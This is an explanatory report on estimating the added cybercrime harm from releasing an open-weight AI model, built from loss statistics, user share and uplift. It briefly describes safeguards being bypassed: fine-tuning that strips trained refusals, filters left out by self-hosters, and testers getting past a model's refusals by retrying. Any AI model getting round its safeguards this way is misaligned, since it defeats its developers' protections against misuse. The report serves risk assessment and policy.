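# Estimating the Harm an Open-Weight AI Model Could Add to Cybercrime from Loss Statistics

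## What the estimate is for and how it is built

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify without the developer's oversight. Examples include Meta's Llama models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Criminals can use such models for cybercrime, which includes both attacks on computers (such as breaking into a network or locking a company's files for ransom) and online fraud. One way to estimate how much harm a release would add is to start from the annual cost of cybercrime. The analyst makes assumptions about what share of that cost comes from offenders who would use the model and how much more harm they would do with it, then compares the result with a threshold for unacceptable harm.

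### Why nobody can take a release back

A model's weights, also called parameters, are the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn an input into an output. Anyone with the weights file and enough computing power can run the model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most open-weight models are not open source in the usual sense, because developers do not release the training code and data. This hardly matters for crime, since an offender can use the model without them.

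The developer of a closed model keeps it on servers it controls and gives customers access through an app or a programming interface. The developer can therefore check who they are, watch for misuse, ban accounts, and change or withdraw the model. In April 2025, after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, which the company could not roll back in this way. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign person use two of its closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not verify each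 user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off worldwide, as Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*. It could not have done this if it had published the weights. Websites that host weights can delete their copies, and Bengio and colleagues think this puts off many casual users, but a motivated user will find a copy elsewhere.

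Blocking misuse is hard for much the same reason. Some safeguards, such as filters that screen requests, sit outside the model, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can leave them out. Others are refusals that the developer has trained into the weights, which fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) can remove. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned for this purpose. Often an offender would not need to fine-tune the model. In the tests behind *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, and the testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times. Developers can also try to keep dangerous material out of the training data. That has worked fairly well for biology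 in some studies, but whether it can work for hacking is still an open question, because attackers and defenders draw on the same knowledge.

The developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) concede that after release a developer cannot monitor deployments, detect patterns of abuse or trace a misuse back to its source. Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, wrote the framework jointly with the safety organisation Concordia AI. This is probably the most awkward consequence of release for anyone making an estimate, because there is no log from which to count the criminals using the model.

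The same openness has benefits. A hospital can run the model without sending patient data to anyone, a small team can adapt it to a neglected language, and security staff can inspect it and run it on their own systems. An estimate of added cybercrime does not include these benefits, so it can be only one part of a decision about whether to release a model.

### The question, and who asks it

The estimate is for judging how much cybercrime the release of an open-weight model would add in a year, and whether that is too much. The relevant risk is marginal, meaning the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Small additions over many releases can still accumulate into a large one.

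Developers need the estimate before they release a model's weights, because it is of no use to them afterwards. Some developers of closed models already word their safety policies in terms of added harm. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on additional expected harm "at severe scale", while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model could cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models, and recommend setting the pre-release triggers for these models more conservatively than for closed ones.

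Governments ask this question too, sometimes with only days to answer it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the model's hacking ability between those dates and published their results on 23 July.

Outside researchers have done most of the work on putting the question in monetary terms. In *Global Cybercrime Damages*, Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026) of the research institute GovAI begin by asking whether to draw the line at a 10% rise in cybercrime, a doubling, or somewhere else. They argue that nobody can choose sensibly without first knowing how much cybercrime there is.

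### Why start from recorded crime

A base rate is how often something happens, or how much it costs, before considering the specifics of a case. Forecasters commonly start with the base rate and then adjust it. Here the base rate is the yearly loss from cybercrime and the yearly number of attacks, and the adjustment is the effect of the new model.

The obvious alternative is to test the model. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) had Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The two institutes concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. This is a serious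 finding that crime records could not have provided.

But the simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm, and its builders had deliberately included a workable path through it. The result also doesn't show how many people would use the model against a real company, which companies they would choose, or what the victims would lose. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) make the general objection in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that abilities are a source of risk, but measuring them does not measure the risk. Zhang (2026) adds in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* that assessments before release routinely leave their assumptions about the offender unstated, so two tests of the same ability may be designed around quite different criminals.

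A case from October 2026 shows the gap between a model's abilities and the harm it causes. The research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who opened it in the Firefox browser. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, accepts that this could have serious consequences, but notes that finding the flaw is only one of several steps, because an attacker still has to plant the page and get people to visit it. The attacker would presumably also have to find files worth stealing. Loss figures already reflect all these steps, because they result from real offenders attacking the targets they choose, with many attempts failing.

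Most of the harm that loss figures miss is new. An attack that almost nobody could carry out last year accounts for little of last year's losses, and multiplying that small amount by a percentage gives a small number whether or not the danger is small. Lukosiute and colleagues note that AI might create categories of damage that the data do not yet contain, such as attacks that plant hidden instructions for the AI systems that businesses now use. The method misses a single disaster of unprecedented scale for the same reason. The existing data are also poor. Victims report only a fraction of cybercrimes, definitions differ, and published figures for worldwide losses range from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions.

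Analysts usually estimate the scale of harm from recorded crime and use tests of the model as evidence of how much it would help criminals, since neither source can replace the other.

### The calculation

The estimate needs six quantities.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| L | baseline loss | yearly cost of cybercrime without the model, for a stated country and set of crimes | measured, with adjustments |
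| N | baseline attacks | yearly number of attacks behind that loss, counted as attempts, successes or complaints | partly measured |
| s | user share | fraction of the baseline loss that comes from offenders who would use the model | usually assumed |
| u | uplift | proportional rise in the harm those offenders cause, compared with their next best tool | inferred |
| E | new-entrant harm | yearly harm from people who would commit no cybercrime without the model | usually assumed |
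| T | harm threshold | amount of harm at which a law, a company policy or an analyst says the risk needs action | chosen |

A count of the attacks in which offenders would use the model needs only N:

facilitated attacks = N × (share of attacks by users of the model)

This count is rough because it assumes that users rely on the model in every attack and leaves out any extra attacks that having the model leads them to make.

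The harm takes one more step:

added harm = L × s × u + E

The formula comes from splitting the baseline loss into two parts. Offenders who would use the model cause s × L of it, and everyone else causes the rest. After the release, the users' part grows to s × L × (1 + u) and the other part stays the same, so the loss increases by L × s × u. New entrants caused none of the baseline loss, so their harm can't be calculated as a percentage increase and must be added as a separate amount of money. The analyst then checks whether the total exceeds T.

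The difference between the two formulas matters because a facilitated attack is not necessarily an added one. An added attack is one that would not have happened, or would not have succeeded, without the model. If a fraudster uses the new model to write an e-mail that he would otherwise have written with an older one, and sends it to the same victims with the same success, the attack is facilitated but not added. There can therefore be millions of facilitated attacks even when u, and therefore the added harm from existing offenders, is zero.

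The two shares also differ. Suppose one ransomware gang uses the model and a hundred petty scammers do not. The gang may account for very few of the attacks but most of the losses, which would make s large even though the share of attacks is tiny. Anyone who sets s from a survey of how many criminals use AI is assuming, probably without noticing, that users and non-users do the same damage on average.

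Uplift packs several things together. Anterola and colleagues use a formula of the same family in which the harm from each type of attack is the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the harm per success, and the added harm is that product with AI minus the product without it. A model could raise any of the three. If it raises more than one, the increases multiply: 1 + u is the growth in attempts times the growth in the success rate times the growth in harm per success. They then scale the result with a multiplier for how the developer releases the model, which can exceed one for open weights. (They also write this multiplier with the letter s. It has nothing to do with the user share.)

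Lukosiute and colleagues give a simpler version, which multiplies the baseline damage by the percentage by which AI increases it. If new entrants are left out, that percentage is s × u. It is useful to estimate s and u separately because a tool that helps many offenders slightly and one that helps a few enormously can give the same product, but the evidence for each would look quite different. If neither can be estimated well, one can still calculate the break-even product, T ÷ L, which is how large s × u would have to be for the added harm to reach the threshold.

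The formula can mislead in two places even when the arithmetic is right. One is the baseline for u. Murray and colleagues compare against an offender who makes little or no use of AI, which is reasonable for studying the effect of AI as a whole. For a single release, this baseline overstates the uplift because it credits the new model with help that offenders already get from older ones. Recent loss figures also include some AI-assisted crime, so applying an uplift measured from this baseline to them counts part of the effect twice.

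The other is defence, which the formula leaves out. Defenders can use the same model to find and fix flaws, which may reduce losses across the whole of L, including those caused by offenders who never use the model. Lukosiute and colleagues think the net effect of AI on cybercrime could even be beneficial, though they expect large companies and rich countries to gain more from better defences than hospitals or small firms. Unless the analyst accounts for defence separately, the result is the harm before defenders respond.

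### Which inputs anyone has measured

L has the best evidence, from surveys of victims' losses and police tallies of complaints. Extrapolating from a survey in one country to a worldwide figure still requires several multipliers chosen by judgement. N is less reliable because its sources count different things. A blocked phishing email, a break-in and a police complaint may each count as one attack.

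Researchers infer u from test results and expert opinion, and this evidence can be thin. For example, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion study to Murray and colleagues' methodology, covers nine attack scenarios. Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the uplift for one of them through a structured process. To produce estimates at scale, the researchers experimented with using language models, and a single expert checked the results for implausible values.

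The remaining terms, s and E, have usually not been measured. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) describes underground markets that sell modified models and AI-powered hacking services, and criminals who are growing more comfortable using AI in their routine work. This reporting suggests that s is rising, but it does not provide a figure for s. It also raises a problem of definition, since a criminal who buys such a service may benefit from an open-weight model without ever running one. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in their own model. They base the total loss on outside evidence, but the attack volumes, success rates and release multipliers are their own illustrative values.

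The evidence on E is mixed. Tse and colleagues observe that running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes a lot of computing power and skill, which would keep most beginners out. But a beginner can rent access to a copy that someone else runs, which need not cost much. AISI estimated from DeepSeek's advertised prices that a long simulated attack with V4-Pro cost $1.19, compared with about $85 for closed models. Leaving E out for lack of data would set it to zero, which is also an assumption and can only lower the estimate.

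## Choosing a loss figure and turning it into a number of attacks

Apart from new-entrant harm, the estimate is proportional to the baseline loss L. An analyst who uses $5 trillion when the true figure is $500 billion will overstate that part of the added harm tenfold, however carefully they choose the other inputs. Choosing a high figure to be cautious could also lead to unwarranted bans. The opening post of the LessWrong thread *Is cybercrime really costing trillions per year?* raises the concern that regulators might ban AI models they expect to add $10 billion a year to cybercrime. If cybercrime cost over a trillion dollars a year, a tool that made attackers 1% more productive would cross that line, and so might much ordinary software.

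Analysts take L from complaint registers, victim surveys, records of insurance claims and ransom payments, or headline figures from security companies. These sources vary in quality, but much of their disagreement comes from measuring different things.

### Complaint registers

The best-known register is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), which collects reports of online crime, mostly from Americans. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses at $20.877 billion from 1,008,597 complaints. The *2024 IC3 Annual Report* put them at $16.6 billion from 859,532 complaints.

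FBI analysts review complaints, assign each a single crime type and adjust the loss where appropriate, which makes IC3 more detailed than most sources. Some people complain more than once, so the number of complaints is a little too high, though the FBI removes duplicate losses where it can. It is unclear whether the losses are net of money that victims later got back. In 2025 the FBI tried to stop 3,900 fraudulent transfers worth $1.16 billion and got $679 million of it frozen. The frozen money is about 3% of the year's losses, so it hardly changes L. The total also includes almost $1.6 billion in losses from complainants outside the United States.

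Complaints that mention AI account for $893 million of the 2025 losses, or about 4%. The true share is probably higher, because victims often can't tell how a criminal wrote a message or found a target.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, runs a second register. Adding its figures to IC3's could count some losses twice, because the same victim can complain to both. For investment scams in 2025, the IC3 figure is $8.6 billion, and AARP, an organisation for older Americans, quotes an FTC figure of $7.9 billion. Much of this money is probably included in both figures.

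### Fraud, hacking and ransomware in one total

Most of IC3's total has little to do with breaking into computers. Online fraud makes up 85% of the 2025 losses. The FBI's "cyber threats" group for that year covers five crime types: data breaches at organisations, ransomware, other malware, botnets (groups of computers that a criminal controls remotely) and SIM swaps (in which a criminal takes over a victim's phone number). Together they account for $518 million, or 2.5% of the year's losses.

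The boundary between hacking and fraud depends heavily on definitions. In business email compromise, which cost $3 billion in 2025, a fraudster typically impersonates a supplier or colleague to redirect a payment. The FBI treats this as fraud, although the fraudster may start by breaking into an email account. The FBI also drew the boundary differently in its 2024 and 2025 reports. Its "cyber threats" group for 2024 had losses of $1.571 billion and 263,455 complaints, which is exactly the sum of the complaints for six crime types. Those six include personal data breaches and phishing (messages that impersonate a company to get money or passwords), neither of which is in the 2025 group. The 2025 group has only about 10,000 complaints, so someone who compared the two totals would wrongly conclude that hacking had fallen by 96% in a year.

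The split matters because analysts often estimate uplift from tests of hacking. If an analyst applies the uplift from a simulated attack on a company network to the whole $20.9 billion, they are applying it mostly to losses from fake investments, redirected payments and bogus technical support.

Complaint data miss most of the cost of ransomware, software that locks a victim's computers until the victim pays. IC3 recorded $12.5 million in ransomware losses from 3,156 complaints in 2024. FinCEN (2025), the financial crimes office of the US Treasury, used reports that financial firms file under the Bank Secrecy Act. For the same year, it counted about $734 million in ransom payments from 1,476 incidents, which is about 59 times as much money from fewer than half as many cases.

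The FBI warns that its ransomware figure is artificially low. It leaves out lost business, time, wages, files and equipment, as well as the cost of outside specialists who repair the damage. Some victims report no loss amount, and IC3 doesn't count cases reported directly to an FBI field office. The missing downtime can't explain the gap with FinCEN's figure, which includes only ransoms. Most of the ransom money must be missing from the complaints. The IC3 figure for 2025, $32.3 million, comes with the same warning.

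FinCEN's records are also incomplete. They leave out any payment that no financial firm noticed and reported, and they include no loss for a hospital that refused to pay and spent a month rebuilding its systems.

Insurance records are skewed the other way, towards expensive cases. Advisen, a company that supplies data to insurers, had a database of about 900 cyber incidents from 2005 to 2015 with cost estimates. Lukosiute and colleagues point out that such databases capture incidents that made the news or that the victim had to disclose by law. A small firm that lost a few thousand dollars is unlikely to appear in one. These records can help estimate the cost of a severe attack, but they are a poor guide to the cost of a typical attack or to total losses.

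### Surveys of victims

Researchers can avoid the reporting problem by surveying a random sample of people or businesses. For example, the UK government's *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025*, an official statistic, covered 2,180 businesses, of which 43% had experienced a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. Only 16% of those had suffered a harmful outcome, such as stolen money or lost access to files. The most disruptive incident cost these harmed businesses £8,260 on average.

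Surveys measure rare, expensive events poorly. The British cost data include fewer than 80 businesses with 250 or more employees, and a few British companies employ over 100,000 people. The average could change a great deal depending on whether the sample includes one of these companies and whether that company had a bad year. The department responsible for the survey cautions against extrapolating from its cost figures.

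### Trillion-dollar headlines

The largest figures come from companies with something to sell. Cybersecurity Ventures, in text reprinted in the Journal of Cyber Policy's *Cybercrime To Cost The World $12.2 Trillion Annually By 2031*, reaches its 2031 total by assuming growth of 2.5% a year. That rate implies about $10.5 trillion for 2025, roughly a tenth of world output. One participant in the LessWrong thread noted that an earlier figure of $8 trillion would mean $1,000 a year for every person on Earth. The participant also noted that readers had to give their name, company, role and business email address to download the report, which suggested to them that the report was meant to find customers.

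Luca Righetti, who later co-wrote the GovAI study, replied in the same thread in October 2024 that he had found no public method behind these numbers. He did find one for another well-known figure, $1.5 trillion, but more than half of that ($800 billion) came from illegal online markets, which most people would not call cybercrime.

The high figures can be defended as estimates of a broader kind of cost. Another participant observed that "cost" can mean money spent or stolen, or it can mean how much bigger the economy would be without cybercrime. The vendors' list includes lost productivity, stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, so it uses the broader meaning. A broad figure is still unsuitable as L if the harm threshold counts only direct losses.

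Some large figures do not estimate yearly losses. *Estimating the Global Cost of Cyber Risk* (Dreyer and colleagues, 2018), published by the RAND Corporation, presents three models with totals of $799 billion, $10.1 trillion and $22.5 trillion. Lukosiute and colleagues explain that the two lower figures measure what could be lost if attackers hit everything exposed, with no probability that an attack will happen. The $10.1 trillion model counts as exposed even assets that no hacker could reach, such as a cornfield. The $22.5 trillion figure, which would be about 22% of world output, assumes that every company loses the same share of revenue as the companies in its industry that appear in the Advisen database.

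Not every estimate involving a security vendor reaches trillions of dollars. *The Cost of Cybercrime* (Gross, 2018) describes one by the security company McAfee and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, that put the cost at $600 billion a year, or 0.8% of world output. This is close to GovAI's later result.

### How GovAI reached $500 billion

Lukosiute and colleagues collected 27 estimates of various parts of cybercrime. Seven came directly from the original source, and the team roughly calculated the other 20 from published data. For their main estimate, they combined the three sources they considered most reliable, one each for direct losses (money that goes to criminals), response costs (such as investigation and repair) and defence spending. They excluded most indirect costs, such as lost trade secrets and damaged reputations.

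For businesses they start from the British survey:

43% × 16% × £8,260 ≈ £568, or about $726 per business

$726 × 3 × 1.43 million businesses × 1.8 × 32 ≈ $180 billion

They round this to $200 billion, of which about $125 billion is response costs. The factor of 32 scales the figure from British to world output. The 3 and the 1.8 need explaining.

The team multiplied by 3 because the survey records the cost of only a business's worst incident of the year. If no other incident cost anything, the multiplier would be 1 and the world total would be about $60 billion. The team calculated that a business with any breach or attack experiences about 20 a year. If all of them cost as much as the worst, the total would be about $1.2 trillion. The team chose 3 because a few incidents probably cause most of the damage. That seems sensible, but it is a guess, and no other step in the business calculation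 has such a wide range.

The factor of 1.8 adds the public sector, which the cost figures leave out. Government spending is about 44% of British output, so the team divides by the remaining 56%. The factor is probably too high, because much government spending consists of pensions and benefits, which go to households and do not correspond to government computers that a criminal could attack.

For individuals they use *A Large-Scale Measurement of Cybercrime Against Individuals*, in which Breen, Herley and Redmiles (2022) surveyed about 10,000 American adults in 2020 about six kinds of crime. Multiplying the share of people affected by the average loss for each kind, and adding up, gives about $49 per adult per year. The rest is scaling:

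$49 × 1.25 ÷ 0.30 × 267 million adults × 3.8 ≈ $207 billion

The 1.25 adjusts for inflation, and the 3.8 is the ratio of world to US output. Dividing by 0.30 accounts for crimes outside the survey, because the six crimes it covered made up only about 30% of cybercrime against individuals in IC3's complaints. This is the weakest step. The GovAI team reports that the share had fallen to 14% by 2024. Their table lists 14% as the input, but the calculation beneath it divides by 30%. With 14%, losses to individuals would be about $440 billion and the overall total about $740 billion. The table also gives a result of $240 billion, which matches neither percentage. Scaling by the number of complaints also assumes that crimes outside the survey cost as much per case as those in it, but they include investment fraud, which costs far more.

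Bank and card fraud contributes $38 of the $49, and only about 1% of respondents lost money that way. More than three quarters of the worldwide figure for individuals is therefore based on the losses of roughly a hundred Americans in 2020.

To estimate the cost of defence, the team takes three market research figures for world spending on cybersecurity in 2024, which range from $155 billion to $244 billion, and settles on $200 billion. Some of that money pays for responding to attacks, a cost the business figure already includes. Nobody knows how much, so the team assumes it is half and counts only the other $100 billion.

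The sum is about $500 billion a year, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The interval is wide because the authors are, by their own account, highly uncertain, and the alternatives above suggest they are right to be. The estimate is still the best published starting point for L, mainly because readers can inspect every step and change any multiplier they disagree with.

It is not entirely clear whether the $500 billion includes downtime. The definitions exclude time when staff could not work as an indirect cost, but the £8,260 from the British survey includes staff time. The total therefore includes some downtime but excludes most of the revenue a factory loses while it is closed.

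### Scaling complaints up to the world

A quicker way to get L is to multiply IC3's losses to account for unreported crimes and the rest of the world. In his 2024 forum answer, Righetti took reported losses of $5–10 billion a year and multiplied them by 4, because the US produces about a quarter of world output, and by 2 for under-reporting. He put the result at roughly $50–100 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues, including Righetti, made the same kind of calculation in 2026 as a check and got $630.8 billion.

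| Calculation | Reported losses | Under-reporting | US to world | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forum answer, 2024 | $5–10 billion | × 2 | × 4 | $50–100 billion |
| GovAI check, 2026 | $16.6 billion | × 10 | × 3.8 | $631 billion |
| 2024 multipliers with 2025 losses | $20.9 billion | × 2 | × 4 | $167 billion |
| 2026 multipliers with 2025 losses | $20.9 billion | × 10 | × 3.8 | $793 billion |

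With the same losses, the two sets of multipliers differ almost fivefold, and all of that comes from the allowance for under-reporting.

The factor of 10 comes from a head of IC3, who said that complaints in 2016 represented 10% to 12% of American cybercrime victims. Estimates from Britain and the EU are similar, at about 10% to 18%. But these are shares of victims or incidents, while L is an amount of money. Someone who loses their retirement savings is presumably more likely to contact the FBI than someone who loses $40 on a fake pair of shoes. If so, IC3's complaints cover a larger share of the losses than of the victims, and 10 is too high. Righetti's factor of 2 was "by dollar value", but he gave no source for it. The GovAI team acknowledges the problem and says that if victims reported 90% of cybercrimes, the world total would be about $70 billion. They have low to moderate confidence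 in the calculation.

Other American estimates vary too widely to settle the matter. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) puts the true US cost of online scams and crimes in 2024 at $119 billion or more, about 7 times IC3's figure. The FTC has estimated that all consumer fraud in 2024 may have cost as much as $195.9 billion, nearly 16 times the $12.5 billion consumers reported to it, according to PYMNTS's *Consumer Fraud Losses Quintupled Since 2020, FTC Says*. People aged 60 and over reported $2.4 billion of losses that year. ConsumerAffairs' *Older Americans lost $2.4 billion to scams in 2024, FTC says* gives the agency's estimate of their true losses as $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion, depending on the method, which is about 4 to 34 times the reported amount.

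GovAI's main estimate is a useful cross-check because it doesn't start from IC3's losses. It includes about $275 billion in direct losses worldwide ($200 billion for individuals and $75 billion for businesses), which implies about $72 billion for the US. IC3's $16.6 billion is 23% of that, so the multiplier would be a little over 4. A factor between 2 and 10, with a central value around 4, therefore seems reasonable for monetary losses, though the surveys behind it are shaky too.

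Multiplying IC3's total by output counts foreign victims twice, because the total already includes them. Removing their $1.6 billion lowers the 2025 result by about 8%. A larger problem is the assumption that criminals take the same share of output everywhere. Rich countries may be more tempting targets than their output suggests, and conflicts between states affect who gets attacked. The security company Kaspersky finds less ransomware in Russia and its neighbours, probably because many of the gangs operate from there and avoid local victims.

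If losses were proportional to economic output, estimates from different countries should scale up to similar world totals, but a British and an American estimate differ by a factor of about six. Righetti based the British estimate on *Measuring the Changing Cost of Cybercrime*, by Anderson and colleagues (2019), in which perhaps 6% of people in Britain fall victim to a scam and lose $200 on average. That comes to about $800 million for Britain and, scaled by output, about $35 billion for the world. The American survey of individuals leads to $207 billion. The two estimates cover different years and different crimes, which must explain part of the gap.

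Righetti also checked his estimate against illegal cryptocurrency transactions of $5–20 billion a year, which imply a total of $15–60 billion if they are a third of it. In another check, he took the $67 billion US cost of computer crime from a 2005 FBI survey and multiplied it by 4 and by 2 to get about $540 billion. The doubling is questionable because a survey already includes people who never reported the crime. After adding the survey, he raised his overall range from $10–100 billion to about $30–300 billion.

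An analyst who needs a figure for only one country can avoid the problem of scaling national losses up to a worldwide total. If the threshold is worldwide, the analyst has to scale them, and reporting a range of results is more honest than reporting a single number.

### Which part of the total belongs in L

L should include only losses that would grow if offenders did more harm. This excludes most of GovAI's $100 billion in defence spending. If a model helped criminals steal 10% more, companies would not automatically spend 10% more on firewalls, though they might spend more later. GovAI used the full $500 billion when it remarked that a 20% rise in cybercrime would cross some companies' thresholds. Without defence spending, L is about $400 billion.

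L should also match the evidence on uplift. For a model that helps people write convincing messages in many languages, losses from fraud against individuals and from business email compromise are relevant. For a model that helps people break into networks, the business figure of about $200 billion is a better starting point, though it includes some fraud. The analyst should state the year of the figure as well, since losses reported to IC3 rose by 26% between 2024 and 2025.

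### From losses to a number of attacks

Analysts often calculate N, the number of attacks, by dividing L by the average loss per attack. The FBI gives an average loss per complaint of $19,372 for 2024 and $20,699 for 2025.

The FBI calculates its $19,372 average by dividing total losses by all 859,532 complaints, but only 256,256 of those reported an actual loss. The other 70% were about attempts that failed, or about harm that didn't cost money. Among people who lost money, the average was about $65,000. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) wrongly describes $19,372 as the loss of the average victim.

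The average also hides enormous differences between crimes. These are the figures for some of the main types in 2025, with the losses divided by the number of complaints:

| Crime type | Complaints | Losses (millions) | Mean loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 | $1,127 |
| Extortion | 89,129 | $122 | $1,374 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 | $8,950 |
| Personal data breach | 67,456 | $1,315 | $19,493 |
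| Tech support fraud | 47,794 | $2,135 | $44,664 |
| Data breach at an organisation | 3,963 | $435 | $109,826 |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8,649 | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3,047 | $123,005 |
| All complaints | 1,008,597 | $20,877 | $20,699 |

Phishing makes up 19% of complaints and 1% of losses. Investment fraud and business email compromise together make up under 10% of complaints and 56% of losses. The average loss per complaint for personal data breaches is near the overall average, but few other types are close to it.

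Suppose a new model led to 10% more phishing complaints, or about 19,000. At the overall average loss per complaint, they would add $397 million in losses, but at the average for phishing they would add $22 million. Using the overall average would therefore overstate the damage by a factor of 18. For investment fraud, it would understate the damage by a factor of almost 6. A 10% increase there is about 7,300 complaints, which would add $151 million at the overall average but $865 million at the average for investment fraud.

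Phishing's average loss is low partly because the FBI assigns each complaint a single crime type. When a phishing message leads to a large theft from a company, the loss probably appears under business email compromise. A model that improves phishing could therefore raise losses in several rows of the table. The averages are also unstable. Phishing cost $362 per complaint in 2024 and three times as much in 2025, although the number of complaints barely changed.

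Losses vary just as much within a type. In 2024 the FBI received 59,271 complaints about text messages demanding payment of a fake road toll, with total losses of $129,624, or about $2 per complaint. It also received 525 complaints about gold courier scams, in which criminals persuade people to hand over cash or precious metals to a courier. Those losses totaled $219 million, or about $417,000 per complaint. In FinCEN's ransomware data for 2024, the average is about $497,000 per incident, while SecurityWeek gives the median for a single payment as $155,257. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because a victim may pay in several instalments, but one would expect such a gap when a few very large ransoms raise the average.

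In distributions like these, a small number of cases can also cause most of a change in the total. Reported fraud losses of older Americans rose from about $600 million in 2020 to $2.4 billion in 2024, and the FTC (2025) attributes this largely to losses of more than $100,000. Even a large increase in scams that take little from each victim, such as fake toll messages, would barely change the total, so an analyst estimating how much a model could add to losses should ask whether it helps with the rare attacks that cause large losses.

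### Attempts, successes and complaints

The British survey shows how much the unit matters. The UK has about 1.43 million businesses with employees. If 43% had a breach or attack, and 16% of those were harmed, about 98,000 businesses suffered at least one successful attack in the year. But the businesses that had any breach or attack averaged about 20 each, which makes about 12 million attacks, most of which did no damage. N for British businesses is about 98,000 if it counts harmed businesses, or about 12 million if it counts attacks. Losses from each business's worst incident total about £810 million, which is £8,260 per harmed business but only about £68 per attack.

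Complaints are another unit, one that includes many failed attempts and leaves out most successful ones. Counts and losses need different multipliers to account for unreported crime. The estimate that 10% to 12% of victims complain applies to counts, and it suggests that IC3's one million complaints represent about ten million incidents a year. If total losses are only about four times reported losses, as GovAI's surveys imply, the average loss across all incidents is about $9,000, less than half the average the FBI publishes. Dividing a loss figure that includes unreported crime by the FBI's average therefore gives too few attacks.

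The choice of average loss can affect the estimated number of attacks more than any other input. Dividing $400 billion by IC3's overall average for 2025 gives about 19 million attacks a year worldwide. Using the average among complainants who lost money gives about 6 million, the phishing average gives 355 million, and the business email compromise average gives 3 million.

The safest method is to divide losses by the average loss separately for each type of crime, using figures that cover the same victims and costs, and then add up the results. The unit of N should also match the evidence on uplift. If a model lets a fraudster send more messages, N should count attempts, and if it makes each message more convincing, the analyst also needs the success rate. For an estimate in money, it is often better not to calculate N, because the formula for added harm doesn't contain it and converting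 losses into attacks and back only adds the error of a badly chosen average.

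## What share of offenders would use the strongest open model

Analysts usually have to assume a value for the user share, s, because it depends on what criminals will do with a model that often hasn't been released yet. Nobody can survey a representative sample of criminals, and there are no usage logs for a model that people run themselves. Some evidence can narrow the range, though all of it measures something slightly different from s.

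The estimate is usually about the strongest open model, meaning the open-weight model that is best at the task in question on a given date. A weaker release would normally add little to what offenders can already download.

### Offenders, attacks and losses

Someone who says that 10% of cybercrime involves a model could mean 10% of offenders, 10% of attacks or 10% of losses. Only the share of losses is s. Suppose that 1,000 offenders cause $100 million of losses a year through a million attacks, and that 100 of them use the model. These invented figures show how much depends on who the 100 are:

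| | Users are petty scammers | Users are ransomware criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of offenders | 10% | 10% |
| Attacks by users | 300,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of attacks | 30% | 0.5% |
| Average yearly loss caused by each user | $20,000 | $400,000 |
| Losses caused by users | $2 million | $40 million |
| Share of losses (s) | 2% | 40% |

The share of offenders is the same in both columns, but s is 20 times higher if the users are ransomware criminals. The share of attacks is higher if the users are scammers, because scammers send messages in bulk while ransomware criminals pick a few targets.

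If p is the share of offenders who use the model, and r is the average loss a user causes divided by the average loss a non-user causes, then:

s = p × r ÷ (p × r + 1 − p)

In the example, r is about 0.18 for the scammers and 6 for the ransomware criminals. A perfect census of offenders would give the analyst p, but the analyst would still need evidence about r.

### What offenders write on forums

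Most research on criminals' use of AI relies on forums where they swap advice and advertise services. For *All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), Sundriyal, Raharja and colleagues collected about 373,000 posts and comments from nine fraud-related communities on Dread, a forum on the anonymous Tor network. They searched for 32 AI-related expressions, such as ChatGPT, Llama and deepfake, and found at least one in 0.30% of the posts and comments. The share was 1.04% in the hacking community and 0.05% in the one about defrauding banks.

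The 0.30% figure can't be used as a user share because people don't name their tools every time they write about a crime, and 62% of the period covered came before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. After the release, the monthly number of matches rose about twentyfold. Counting posts also gives a lot of weight to a few people, since 8.8% of the members wrote 48.4% of the content. The near absence of AI from the bank fraud community's discussions is harder to interpret. People who carry out bank fraud may rarely use AI, or they may not discuss it in a community that produced only about 6,500 posts and comments in eight years.

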